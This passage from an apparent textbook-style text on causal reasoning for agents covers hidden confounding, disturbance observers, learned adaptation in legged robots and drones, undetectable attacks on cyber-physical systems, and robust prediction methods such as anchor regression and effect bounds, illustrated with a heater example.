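Checking each variable against its direct causes can fail if one of those causes is hidden. In the earlier example where the weather, C, has two values, suppose the agent doesn't record C and a fault raises the vessel's base temperature by 8. Before the fault, the vessel temperature B was 29 at a = 10 only in warm weather, and the yield was 121. After the fault, B is 29 at the same setting only in cold weather, and the yield is 113. Because the yield at the same vessel temperature has dropped by 8, the agent may wrongly conclude that the reaction has changed too.

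In *Beyond Conditional Independence*, Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for evidence that such an explanation can't account for. Suppose the agent records only whether the vessel is hot and whether the yield is good. Before a fault, 80% of trials have a hot vessel and a good yield. After it, 70% have a hot vessel and a bad yield. If the reaction hadn't changed, each hidden state would give a fixed yield in a hot vessel, so no state could belong to both groups, and the two percentages could add up to at most 100%. They add up to 150%, so the reaction must have changed, whatever the hidden influence is. If the sum is below 100%, the test is inconclusive.

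Their algorithm generalises this check. For each variable, it trains two neural-network models of the system, one on normal data and one on abnormal data. The models must share that variable's equation but may differ in all the others. If no such pair can reproduce both sets of data, that variable's equation must have changed. Real data never fit perfectly, so the algorithm ranks variables by how badly the best pair fits.

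Rahman and colleagues tested the algorithm on a light tunnel, a laboratory apparatus with 38 variables and a known causal graph. In each of 52 cases, an experimenter had changed one variable, and the researchers hid that variable from the algorithm. The right answer was the full list of variables that the hidden one directly affects. The algorithm got the list exactly right in about 85% of cases, against 73% for the best alternative. When the changed variable was visible, an alternative found it every time and the new algorithm only 88% of the time, so on this apparatus the new algorithm did better only when the cause was hidden. But in simulated systems of ten variables with nothing hidden, where faults often grew as they spread, the new algorithm recovered every root cause in 54% of cases, against 36% for the best alternative. It needs a lot of data. In simulations with four hidden confounders,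 it recovered every root cause in 63% of cases with 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal observations, but in only 23% with 100 of each.

### Disturbances with only a few values

If H switches between a few values, the agent's data are a mixture of a few simpler datasets, and the agent can try to separate them. Suppose the weather is again either −4 or +4, and the tank's thermometer adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The residuals of C then form two overlapping humps. The probability that a trial was cold is 99.8% if its residual is −3.2, but only 73% if its residual is −0.5.

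The agent usually has to find the humps too. A common method starts with a guess at their positions, calculates each trial's probability of belonging to each hump, uses these probabilities to re-estimate the positions, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. The agent can then fit its equations separately to each group of trials. In the heater system it would find Y = 29 + 6A in cold weather and Y = 61 + 6A in warm weather.

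Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, show how this can remove confounding even without an experiment. In their example, patients on more insulin have higher blood sugar, because a hidden variable, the type of diabetes, affects both the dose and the response. Within each type, more insulin goes with lower blood sugar. Some invented figures show how the reversal works:

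| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, blood sugar | 200 | 180 |
| Type 2, blood sugar | 140 | 120 |
| Average in the records | 146 | 174 |
| Average if everyone got this dose | 170 | 150 |

Half the patients have each type, but 90% of those on the high dose have type 1, and 90% of those on the low dose have type 2. The records therefore weight the types differently for each dose. Once the agent knows the two groups, it can use the same weights for both:

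P(Y | do(a)) = Σᵤ P(u) · P(Y | a, u)

where u is the hidden type. This turns an apparent rise of 28 into a fall of 20.

The method works only if the data determine the groups. A single yes-or-no outcome per patient is not enough, because a 50% recovery rate could come from one group that recovers half the time or from two equal groups with rates of 20% and 80%. Repeated measurements help, because two independent measurements on the same patient would both be positive 34% of the time if there were two groups, compared with 25% if there were one. With two groups, the agent needs at least three such measurements to work out both rates and the size of each group. Sood and Shah list overlapping groups and continuous hidden variables among the open problems.

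Finding two groups proves confounding only if the action is also more common in one group than in the other. The weather splits the heater's data into two groups even when the agent sets the dial by coin toss, with no confounding.

### Testing for confounding

An agent with both passive records and experimental results can compare them to detect a hidden disturbance. The casino's gamblers won 15% of the time when they chose a machine themselves and 30% when the inspectors chose at random. The two rates would have been equal if nothing hidden had influenced both the choice and the outcome. With about 135 plays of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be a third of this gap. The do-see test of Kocaoglu and colleagues makes the same comparison for a pair of variables inside the system.

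The rates in the records and the experiment can also differ because conditions changed between the two. The agent can guard against this by deciding at random, trial by trial, whether to impose an action or let the usual process choose. Two hidden confounders can have effects that cancel, so matching rates don't prove that nothing is hidden.

#### Comparing many environments

In *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2022) propose a test that needs no experiment. It uses records of the same treatment and outcome from many environments, such as hospitals. It checks whether one patient's treatment helps predict the outcome of another patient in the same hospital.

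Suppose a drug does nothing, but doctors give it to 75% of wealthy patients and 25% of poor ones. Wealthy patients recover 80% of the time and poor ones 40%. In half the hospitals 80% of the patients are wealthy, and in the other half 20% are, but nobody records wealth. A patient who got the drug has a 72% chance of recovery if another patient, chosen at random from the same hospital, also got it, and a 67% chance if the other patient didn't. This is because the second patient's treatment is evidence of how wealthy the hospital's patients are, and so of whether the first patient is wealthy.

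If wealth did not affect recovery, the second patient's treatment might still indicate how freely the hospital prescribes, but not how its patients respond. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that, under their assumptions, hidden confounding exists if and only if patient j's treatment T_j still helps to predict patient i's outcome Y_i once T_i and both patients' recorded confounders, X_i and X_j (such as age), are known.

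The proof assumes that the causal graph is the same everywhere, that the outcome doesn't affect the treatment, and that effects never cancel exactly. The most demanding assumption is that the hospitals' prescribing habits, their mix of patients and the patients' responses vary independently. If hospitals that prescribe more also have better nurses, the test can indicate confounding where there is none. The proof does allow the recorded and hidden confounders to vary together, so wealthy patients can be older on average.

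The test also cannot detect a hidden confounder if prescribing habits and the confounder's distribution are the same in every hospital. Karlsson and Krijthe therefore suggest first checking that treatment rates for similar patients differ between hospitals. If they do, a positive result means either confounding or dependence between the mechanisms, and a negative result counts against confounding. With limited data, a negative result may also mean that the test was too weak.

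In simulations, the test detected confounding more often when the confounder was stronger or there were more environments. The number of environments matters most, because each one contributes only one pair of patients to each run of the test. Combining many runs on different pairs helped considerably. An older test, which checks whether outcomes differ between hospitals among patients with the same treatment, gave more false alarms as the hospitals' baseline outcomes diverged. The new test's false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%.

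Karlsson and Krijthe also used records of American twin births, treating states as the environments and simulating the treatments and outcomes. The test detected the confounding when the bias was large but lost power as they adjusted for more of the recorded confounders. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) describes a later method that fits one model of the treatment and another of the outcome in each environment, then tests whether the fitted coefficients vary independently across environments. The heater agent could treat each day as an environment if an operator chose the settings, but a week of records would give it only seven environments.

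### Disturbances that leave no trace

None of these methods can detect a disturbance if the readings would have been the same without it. If H had stayed at +4 throughout, for instance, the agent would have fitted B = 9 + 2A and C = 24, and every residual would be zero. The base level and the constant offset appear in the readings only as a sum, so no experiment on the heater can separate them. The same problem affects mixtures, since weather of −4 or +4 with a base level of 5 is indistinguishable from weather of 0 or +8 with a base level of 1. An agent with outside information, such as a manufacturer's figure for the unheated vessel, could detect the offset. Without that information, the agent's predictions are still correct while the offset lasts.

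An agent can also easily detect a change but be unable to tell where it entered. Suppose the dial slips, so that the heater runs at 12 when the dial shows 10. The vessel is then 4 degrees warmer than expected at every setting. A rise of 4 in the vessel's base level would give the same readings of B, C and Y. To tell the two apart, the agent has to measure something about the heater itself, such as its power consumption.

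*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) gives a general rule for such cases in linear systems. Two disturbances are indistinguishable if the difference between them has no effect on the sensor readings. Here the difference is a dial that runs 2 too high together with a vessel base that is 4 too low, and the two errors cancel. More generally, some disturbance at k points cannot be located if and only if some disturbance at no more than 2k points cannot be detected, so locating a disturbance takes better sensors than detecting one.

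#### What an attacker can hide

Pasqualetti and colleagues study systems that change over time, such as power grids and water networks. They call a disturbance undetectable if the sensor readings match those of an undisturbed run from some possible starting state. Even an agent that has perfect sensors and knows every equation cannot tell the two runs apart.

Suppose the agent's only instrument is a gauge that shows the sum of the vessel's and the tank's temperatures. Each minute, both temperatures move a tenth of the way back to normal. An attacker heats the vessel by one degree and cools the tank by one degree every minute. The gauge reading doesn't change, but the vessel ends up 10 degrees too hot and the tank 10 degrees too cold.

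For linear systems, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that undetectable disturbances exist exactly when the system has what control engineers call an invariant zero. Let F describe how the internal state evolves, G how the disturbance enters it, S how the sensors read the state, and K how the disturbance affects the sensors directly. In the ordinary case, an invariant zero is a number s for which some disturbance d and some nonzero state x satisfy

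(sI − F)x = Gd and Sx + Kd = 0

The first equation means that a disturbance that grows or shrinks like e^(st) keeps the internal state changing in the same way, and the second means that its effects on every sensor cancel. If s is positive, the state can grow without bound while the readings look normal.

Injecting a test signal does not help against the worst attacks. In a linear system, the response to the signal adds to the effect of the attack, so the gauge rises by the same amount with or without the attack. Test signals do expose cruder attacks, such as playing back old sensor recordings, which will not contain the response to a new signal.

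The theorem covers only signals that add to the system, as shift interventions do, so it doesn't rule out detection by a hard intervention, which changes the system itself. If the agent held the vessel at a fixed temperature, the attacker could no longer heat it, and the gauge would fall as the tank cooled.

An accident is very unlikely to produce such an exact balance, but an attacker who knows the equations can calculate it. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole system and its current state. In one of their examples, the attacker steals water from a reservoir in a simulated city network and alters the readings to hide the theft.

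Noise makes concealment easier because an attacker can also stay within the usual variation. With a false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 trials, a rise of 0.4 degrees in the average temperature of the heater's tank, a tenth of a standard deviation, would typically go unnoticed for about 250 trials.

Invariant zeros depend only on the equations, the points where a disturbance could enter and where the sensors are. An agent can therefore look for them in its own model before anything goes wrong, and add sensors that would remove them. In the gauge example, a single thermometer in the vessel is enough, provided the attacker can't alter its readings.

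## Adapting by estimating the disturbance

An agent that cannot measure a disturbance can sometimes work out its current value and compensate for it. In the heater system the yield is Y = 45 + 6A + 4H. If the agent wants a yield of 105 and has an estimate Ĥ of the weather, it should set the dial to

a = 10 − ⅔Ĥ

With a correct estimate, the yield is exactly 105. The agent can base the estimate on earlier trials or on another reading from the current trial.

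### When the past predicts the present

The residuals of earlier trials show what H was, but the agent needs to know what H is now. The past therefore helps only if the disturbance persists. Suppose the weather changes gradually:

H_t = 0.9 · H_(t−1) + noise

Suppose the typical size of H is still 4. The best prediction is 0.9 times the last residual of B or C, and it accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance in H. The yield then typically misses its target by 7 instead of 16. Predictions further ahead account for less of the variance, 35% at five trials ahead and 12% at ten.

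If H is redrawn independently for each trial, the last residual does not help predict the next value of H, and the agent should leave the dial at 10. An agent that corrects anyway, assuming today's weather will match yesterday's, does worse. It typically misses by 23, because it adds yesterday's weather to today's error. Using the full last residual as the estimate helps only if the correlation between successive values of H is above 0.5. The agent can estimate this correlation from its log before it corrects anything, although with a dozen trials the standard error is about 0.3.

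### Reading the disturbance from another variable

An agent can infer H from another variable within the same trial, even if H never persists from one trial to the next. Suppose H also affects the yield directly, so that Y = 10 + 3B + C + H. The agent has to predict the yield of a new unit, another vessel and tank of the same design, where B = 33 and C = 24. Since C = 20 + H, the weather H must be +4, and the yield will be 10 + 99 + 24 + 4 = 137. An agent that ignored H would predict 133.

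If the agent reads the tank before it sets the dial, it can also use the reading to choose the setting. The yield in this version is 45 + 6A + 5H, so when H is +4, setting A to 6⅔ gives exactly 105.

This correction requires knowing the new unit's base level for C. If the base is 24 instead of 20, the same reading means that H is 0 and the yield will be 133. If the base is 28, H is −4 and the yield will be 129. An agent cannot separate the effect of the base level from that of the weather with only one reading of C.

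The agent can estimate the base level by averaging many readings. With independent weather, 16 readings reduce the standard error to 1. The persistent weather described above makes H predictable, but neighbouring readings share most of their weather, so the agent needs about 300 readings to reach the same standard error.

The correction should be smaller when the thermometer is noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, only 80% of the variance in the tank's residual comes from the weather. The best estimate of H is then 0.8 times the residual, or 3.2 when the tank reads 24.

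### The disturbance observer

Control engineers commonly use a disturbance observer to estimate disturbances from past readings. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control and Its Applications* (Sariyildiz, Oboe and Ohnishi, 2019) traces the method to Ohnishi's 1983 proposal for servo motors. Engineers have since used it in hard-disk drives, surgical robots and commercial motor drivers.

For an agent that wants to hold the vessel at 25 degrees, a simple disturbance observer works as follows:

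1. Predict the vessel's temperature from the dial setting, as 5 + 2a.
2. Compare the prediction with the reading to get the residual r.
3. Filter the residual by moving the old estimate only a fraction g of the way towards it: Ĥ_new = Ĥ_old + g(r − Ĥ_old).
4. Subtract the estimated disturbance by setting the dial Ĥ/2 below 10.

The residual is filtered because it contains sensor noise as well as the effect of the weather. With a large g, the estimate follows the weather quickly but also picks up more of the noise. The table assumes thermometer noise of 2 degrees.

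| g | Error left three trials after H jumps by 8 | Lag if H rises by 0.5 per trial | Typical error from sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Sariyildiz and colleagues give the equivalent rule for a system that runs continuously. If e is the error in the estimate and L is the observer's speed, then

de/dt = −L · e − dH/dt

The error vanishes only if the disturbance is constant. If the disturbance changes at a steady rate, the estimate lags by that rate divided by L. Raising L reduces the lag, but *A Guide to Design Disturbance Observer* (2019) explains that noise and the need for stability limit how fast an observer can be. *Acceleration Measurement Enhances the Bandwidth of Disturbance Observer in Motion Control Systems* (2021) describes designs that relax this limit by measuring acceleration as well as position.

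The observer works even when the cause of the residual is unknown. Ohnishi's 1987 design used a simple linear model of a robot arm and treated everything the model left out, including friction, outside forces and the arm's own nonlinear behaviour, as one fictitious disturbance. This makes the method practical for machines that nobody can model exactly.

Adapting this way is simplest when the disturbance enters at the same place as the control, as an unwanted force on a motor does. In the heater system, lowering the dial by Ĥ/2 cancels the weather's effect on the vessel, but the tank stays warm. To hold the yield at 105, the agent has to lower the dial by ⅔Ĥ, which makes the vessel cooler than usual.

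### Learning to estimate hidden conditions

A legged robot's hidden conditions, such as a slippery floor, a shifting load or weak motors, are harder to put into equations. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to infer such conditions from a robot's recent movements. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, has two training stages, both in simulation.

In the first stage, the simulator supplies 17 quantities that a real robot could not observe, including friction, payload and the strength of each motor. One network compresses them into eight numbers. A second network, the policy, learns to walk using these numbers and the robot's sensor readings.

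In the second stage, another network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last 50 readings and actions, about half a second of walking. It can do this because a joint does not move exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load and the floor. Kumar and colleagues trained this network on walks guided by its own poor early estimates, so it would learn from stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot, it updates the estimate 10 times a second while the policy issues 100 commands a second.

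In simulated tests slightly beyond the training conditions, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time. With the true hidden values it succeeded 76.2% of the time, so better estimates could have added little. A policy trained without an estimate succeeded 62.4% of the time. That is a fairer comparison than switching off the estimator, which reduced success to 52.1%, because the original policy had learned to rely on an estimate.

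Estimating the 17 physical quantities directly worked less well, with a success rate of 56.5%. Different combinations of conditions can have the same effect on the robot's movements, so the robot cannot tell them apart from its readings. If those combinations require the same response, it can adapt well without identifying the actual conditions.

#### Neural-Fly

A drone in wind has a further problem: the force on it depends on its own motion as well as on the wind. An observer that estimates the total force has to chase every change as the drone turns. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, separated the two influences by writing the unexplained force as

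f = φ(x) · w

where x is the drone's state, such as its velocity and tilt, φ is a neural network and w is a short list of coefficients. The network learns before the flight how the force depends on the drone's state. During the flight, the controller estimates only w, which changes with the wind and so persists for longer than the force itself.

O'Connell and colleagues trained the network on 12 minutes of flight, with two minutes in each of six constant winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. They also trained a second network to predict the wind from φ's output and penalised φ when the prediction was right, which left the information about the wind in w. They then flew the drone in figures of eight in a wind tunnel. The table shows its average distance from the intended path, in centimetres.

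| Wind (m/s) | Standard controller | Direct estimate of the force | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| Varying from 6.1 to 10.9 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly still did best at twice the highest wind speed in its training data, although its lead over the direct estimate narrowed. A network trained on a different drone did almost as well, with an error of 9.4 centimetres in the strongest wind.

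### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers extended Rapid Motor Adaptation to two-legged robots, robot arms and hands, according to *DexFormer* (2026). Some newer systems drop the separate estimator and use a single network that adapts from past readings and actions without producing an explicit estimate.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, used this approach with a history of up to 18 seconds instead of half a second. They trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots. The policy covered on average 96% of the distance to a goal on ten simulated models of real robots not used in its training, compared with 99% for policies trained for each robot. A policy that received a description of the robot's body, but had a much shorter memory, covered 78%.

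The longer history lets the policy adapt to larger changes. After the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it learned to walk on the other three legs in two or three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, adapting took seven or eight seconds. An unstable two-legged robot fell on its first attempt but walked on its third, because the network's memory still contained the earlier falls. Training took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot.

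An agent can sometimes adapt with a short history and a small network. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a drone policy with 2,084 parameters that adapts within milliseconds. The method trains separate policies for 1,000 simulated drones, then trains one small network to imitate them all. This network was tested on ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms.

#### Better models of the disturbance

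*Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation* (Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas, 2026) changed how the drone represents a disturbance, approximating the unknown force with a sum of 25 random wave-like functions. During flight, the method adjusts the weights of these functions and how quickly they vary with the drone's state. The table compares the method's typical position error, in centimetres, with that of an estimator based on Rapid Motor Adaptation.

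| Test | Rapid Motor Adaptation | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ordinary air resistance | 14.0 | 3.2 |
| Simulation, force that changes pattern halfway | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Real drone, passing close above a box | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Real drone, varying wind | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Real drone, hanging load | 7.2 | 6.7 |

The large advantage in simulation mostly disappears on the real drone, where Zhou and colleagues slowed the updates to avoid reacting to noise. Much of the simulated gain also comes from the disturbance model rather than the learned policy. A conventional controller with a similar model had an error of 3.5 centimetres under ordinary air resistance.

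For a condition that lasts, an agent can afford to collect more data. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, recorded about 30 minutes of movement under the new condition, used it to correct a learned model of the robot, and retrained the policy inside that model. They tested this on a 19-kilogram two-legged robot carrying 15 kilograms or walking on a slippery floor. The success rates in simulation were:

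| Method | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate, narrow range of training conditions | 3% | 54% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| Friction and load fitted to recorded data | 96% | 0% |
| Retraining in the corrected model | 97% | 99% |

On the real robot, the retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on an oiled surface, while the original policy failed every trial. This method cannot help with a gust, which would end long before the recording finished.

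#### How much the estimate contributes

A learned controller may outperform a classical one even without an estimate of the disturbance. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) proposes separating the effect of learning from the effect of wind information by comparing a classical controller, a learned policy without wind information and a learned policy with it, all in identical simulated conditions.

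Researchers still disagree about when learning is worthwhile. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that active adaptation outperforms training a fixed policy on varied conditions. But in the simulations in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), a classical controller tuned for the specific drone matched or beat learned policies in steady-state accuracy. Those simulations included no controllers that adapt during flight, so they do not show whether online estimation would have done better than the classical controller.

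The two approaches can also work together. *GustPilot* (2026) uses a learned policy to choose the drone's velocity and a fast classical controller to counteract the wind. The policy earned higher rewards in training with this controller than with a standard one, probably because it had less to learn besides navigation.

### When the observations are wrong

Some disturbances corrupt the agent's readings but leave the system itself alone. A camera may go black, for example, or a screen may freeze. *Training a Resilient Q-network against Observational Interference* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, AAAI 2022) presents a method for training a Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each possible action, to withstand such disturbances.

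In their experiments, interference affects each observation independently with a fixed probability, such as 20%. Earlier interference therefore doesn't help the agent tell whether the current observation is reliable, so it has to judge that from the observation itself. Earlier observations still help it work out the true state of the game, because that state persists.

During training, the agent receives a label that tells it whether each observation was corrupted. It learns to predict this label and to use one sub-network for corrupted observations and another for clean ones. In testing, it receives no labels and relies on its own predictions. Rapid Motor Adaptation uses true hidden values in the same way, so both methods need a simulator or some other source of this information before deployment.

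Yang and colleagues measured how often the agent chose the action it would have chosen with a clean observation. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, with random noise on 20% of observations, the resilient network did so 98.5% of the time and an ordinary Q-network did so 72.2% of the time. When the interference was an attack designed to mislead the network, the figures were 98.5% and 9.7%. Giving an ordinary Q-network a separate interference detector trained on the same labels helped in some tasks but not others, so the labels alone do not explain the improvement.

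### How estimation fails

An estimator may face conditions it was not trained on. A version of the resilient network trained only on random noise scored 154 on the pole task under attack, and 96 under both kinds of interference. Training on both raised the score to the target of 195 in every test. Zhou and colleagues likewise attribute the older drone estimator's large errors to its dependence on its training data, and acknowledge that their own method does not handle coefficients outside its training range.

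Training on a wider range of conditions can make a policy cautious and inefficient, as Dai and colleagues found with the gait of a Rapid Motor Adaptation policy trained on a range that included both the heavy load and the slippery floor. The heater agent is a simpler example of what happens when the range is too narrow. If its estimator can only output values between −4 and +4, weather of +12 will leave the yield 32 too high.

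A disturbance can also change faster than the estimate. If the weather alternates between −4 and +4 and the agent always corrects for the last trial, its estimate has the wrong sign every time. The yield then misses its target by 32, compared with 16 without any correction. Filtering with g = 0.2 reduces the error to about 18, which is still worse than not correcting. Control engineers call a related problem the waterbed effect, in which suppressing slow disturbances more strongly can amplify faster ones.

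The most misleading failure occurs when the agent mistakes a real effect for a disturbance and corrects for it. Suppose it tests an additive that warms the vessel by 4 degrees, and leaves its disturbance observer running. The observer attributes the extra heat to the weather and lowers the dial from 10 to 8. The vessel returns to 25 degrees and the yield to 105, so the agent concludes that the additive does nothing. The agent should switch off the correction during the test, or count the change in the dial as part of the result.

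An error in the model can cause the same confusion. Suppose each unit on the dial really adds 2.4 degrees instead of the 2 that the model assumes. At a target of 25 degrees, the observer settles on a false weather estimate of 3⅓, and the agent holds the vessel at exactly 25. If the agent then raises the target to 65, it sets the dial to 28⅓ and the vessel reaches 73 degrees. The agent could not have discovered the error while it stayed at one setting.

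Adaptive controllers have a general form of this problem. Steady operation may give too little information to determine all the coefficients, so their estimates can drift without any visible effect until conditions change. Zhou and colleagues warn that this could cause sudden bursts of bad behaviour in their method, although they saw none in their experiments.

A wrong estimate can be worse than none. On the slippery floor, the fitting method in Dai and colleagues' comparison estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. The resulting policy failed every test, while the policy with no estimate succeeded about half the time.

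An agent can guard against this by testing a correction before using it. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) describes a drone controller that learns a new model of the disturbance while hovering in wind and validates the model before using it. The heater agent can do a similar check by calculating from its log how far each yield would have missed the target with and without the correction. If the weather is independent from trial to trial, the typical error will be 23 with the correction and 16 without it, so the agent should leave the dial alone.

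## Acting robustly without an estimate of the disturbance

If the weather changes independently at every trial and no reading reveals it in time, the heater agent has to act without an estimate of H. It can look for a rule that works in any weather, calculate the worst effect the weather could have and choose accordingly, or refuse to act until it has run an experiment. Each approach's guarantee depends on an assumption about the disturbance.

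Sometimes a hard intervention is enough. When the agent forces the vessel to 25 degrees, the weather affects the yield only through the tank, and the yield misses its target of 105 by 4 instead of 16.

### Predictors that survive a shift

Suppose the agent must predict the yield from the vessel's temperature alone, and it sets the dial to 9 or 11 at random in its training trials. The true effect of temperature is 3, but the weather again raises the slope of a fitted line, to 4 across trials at a single setting and 3.8 across all trials. The best slope for prediction depends on what will change after training.

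The agent can recover the 3 by again dividing the change in the average yield by the change it made in the vessel's temperature. This uses the dial as an instrumental variable, meaning one that moves the supposed cause, is unconnected to the hidden influences, and affects the outcome only through that cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline records in which holidays raise both ticket prices and sales. An agent that learned from these records might conclude that higher prices sell more tickets. Fuel prices can serve as an instrument because they affect sales only through the ticket price.

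#### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise between ordinary regression and instrumental variables. The method needs an "anchor", a known outside source of variation in the training data, such as the dial setting or the batch an observation came from. It chooses the coefficients b that minimise

‖(I − P)(Y − Xb)‖² + γ‖P(Y − Xb)‖²

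X holds the predictors, Y − Xb holds the prediction errors, and P keeps only the part of each error that the anchor explains. With two dial settings, that part is the average error at each setting. The first term measures the errors that remain within a setting, the second measures the systematic error between settings, and γ is the weight on the second.

If γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. As γ grows without limit, the method allows no systematic error between settings, and its answer approaches the instrumental-variable answer. In the heater example, the average objective per trial is 16(4 − b)² + 4γ(3 − b)², and the best slope is 3 + 4/(4 + γ).

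Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, this objective equals the worst expected squared error over a set of shifts. The set contains only shifts in directions the anchor moved the system during training, and γ limits their size. The dial moved the vessel by 2 degrees either way, so the guarantee covers later shifts of up to 2√γ degrees.

Suppose the dial now stays at 10, but new insulation shifts the vessel's temperature by an unknown amount. The table shows the typical error in the predicted yield.

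| Shift in the vessel | γ = 0 (slope 4) | γ = 1 (slope 3.8) | γ = 4 (slope 3.5) | γ → ∞ (slope 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4 |

The causal slope of 3 has the same error in every row, but it is less accurate than a slope of 4 when little has changed. With no shift, the weather can be inferred exactly from the vessel's temperature, and a slope of 4 uses that information while a slope of 3 does not.

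The causal slope does not protect against every change either. If a warmer season raises the average of H by 8, a slope of 4 still predicts every yield exactly, while the causal slope of 3 gives predictions that are 8 too low on average. In a simulated example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a shift in the hidden variable likewise made the true causal coefficient the worst of the predictors they compared.

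The anchor does not have to be a valid instrument. If it affects the outcome or the hidden variable directly, the agent can no longer recover the causal effect, but the guarantee against shifts still holds.

#### Learning from changes in variability

Anchor regression uses only changes in averages. Suppose the dial stays at 10 for two equally long periods, and in the second, someone adds a random disturbance with an average of zero and a variance of 8 to the vessel's base temperature. The vessel's average temperature is the same in both periods, so the period explains none of the errors. Anchor regression then returns a slope of 3.8 whatever the value of γ.

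Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, present a method that also uses changes in variability, called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It minimises

L₀ + γ(L̄ − L₀)

where L₀ is the average squared error in the calmest environment and L̄ is the average over all environments. In the heater example, γ = 4 gives a slope of 3.5, as it did when the dial moved.

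DRIG's guarantee takes a similar form. Let S₀ be the matrix of average squares and products of the outside influences in the calmest environment, and S̄ the average of these matrices over all environments. For linear systems, Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimises the worst-case error over all influences whose matrix does not exceed S₀ + γ(S̄ − S₀). The influences can include shifts in the outcome or in hidden variables. If only the average influences differ between environments, DRIG and anchor regression give the same answer.

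Shen and colleagues also show why an agent might prefer such a compromise even if it knows the true causal coefficients. In one of their examples, the new conditions shift both the outcome and its cause. The causal coefficient's error grows with the shift, while DRIG does much better. Another common approach, minimising the error in the worst training environment, does not protect against shifts larger than those in the training data.

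Choosing γ is difficult because, without data from the new conditions, the user has to judge how large the shifts will be. Shen and colleagues suggest using a small sample when one is available. A hospital that wants to predict intensive-care patients' heart rates after 48 hours, for example, will have admission data for many patients but later heart rates for only a few, and it can use both to calibrate the method.

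### Bounding an effect

An agent may have only records of other people's choices, with no instrument and no chance to experiment. It can still limit the range in which an effect lies. For any action x and outcome y,

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

The limits follow from dividing the population by what each person would choose if left alone. Those who would choose x anyway get the same outcome when someone imposes it, so they contribute exactly P(x, y) to the probability of y under imposed x. The rest, a share of 1 − P(x), have no recorded outcomes under x. The probability is at its lower limit if none of them would have outcome y under x, and at its upper limit if all of them would. *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) traces such bounds to work by James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990.

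In the casino, half the gamblers choose M1 and 15% of them win, so P(x, y) = 0.075. The chance of winning when gamblers are assigned to M1 must therefore lie between 0.075 and 0.575, and the true value is 0.30. More records would not narrow the interval, because its width is the share of gamblers who did not choose M1.

The limits for M2 are the same, so the agent cannot tell which machine is better. In other problems too, the intervals for any two options always overlap or at least touch, so these bounds alone can never prove that one option beats another.

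An instrument can narrow these limits. Suppose the casino gives coupons for M1 to a random half of its visitors, and a coupon persuades half of those drawn to M2 to switch. The people who switch go against instinct, so 45% of them win. Among visitors with coupons, 75% then play M1 and 18.75% play it and win, which gives limits of 0.1875 and 0.4375. Because the coupons are assigned at random, M1 has the same true value in both groups, so the agent can use the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits.

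Zhang and Bareinboim derive the tightest such bounds for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. They find that bandit algorithms given these bounds before the first trial identify the best treatment sooner. Bounds too wide to show which treatment is best can therefore still reduce the number of experiments an agent needs.

### How strong would a confounder have to be?

The bounds above allow for hidden influences of any strength. Sensitivity analysis instead measures how strong a confounder must be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the inspectors have only the casino's records, see that M1 pays out 15% of the time, and conclude that it pays out less often than the legal minimum of 30%.

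Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe the strength of hidden confounding with the marginal sensitivity model. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the model compares everyone's overall odds of receiving a treatment with the odds for those who would have a particular outcome under it. It assumes that the two differ by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding.

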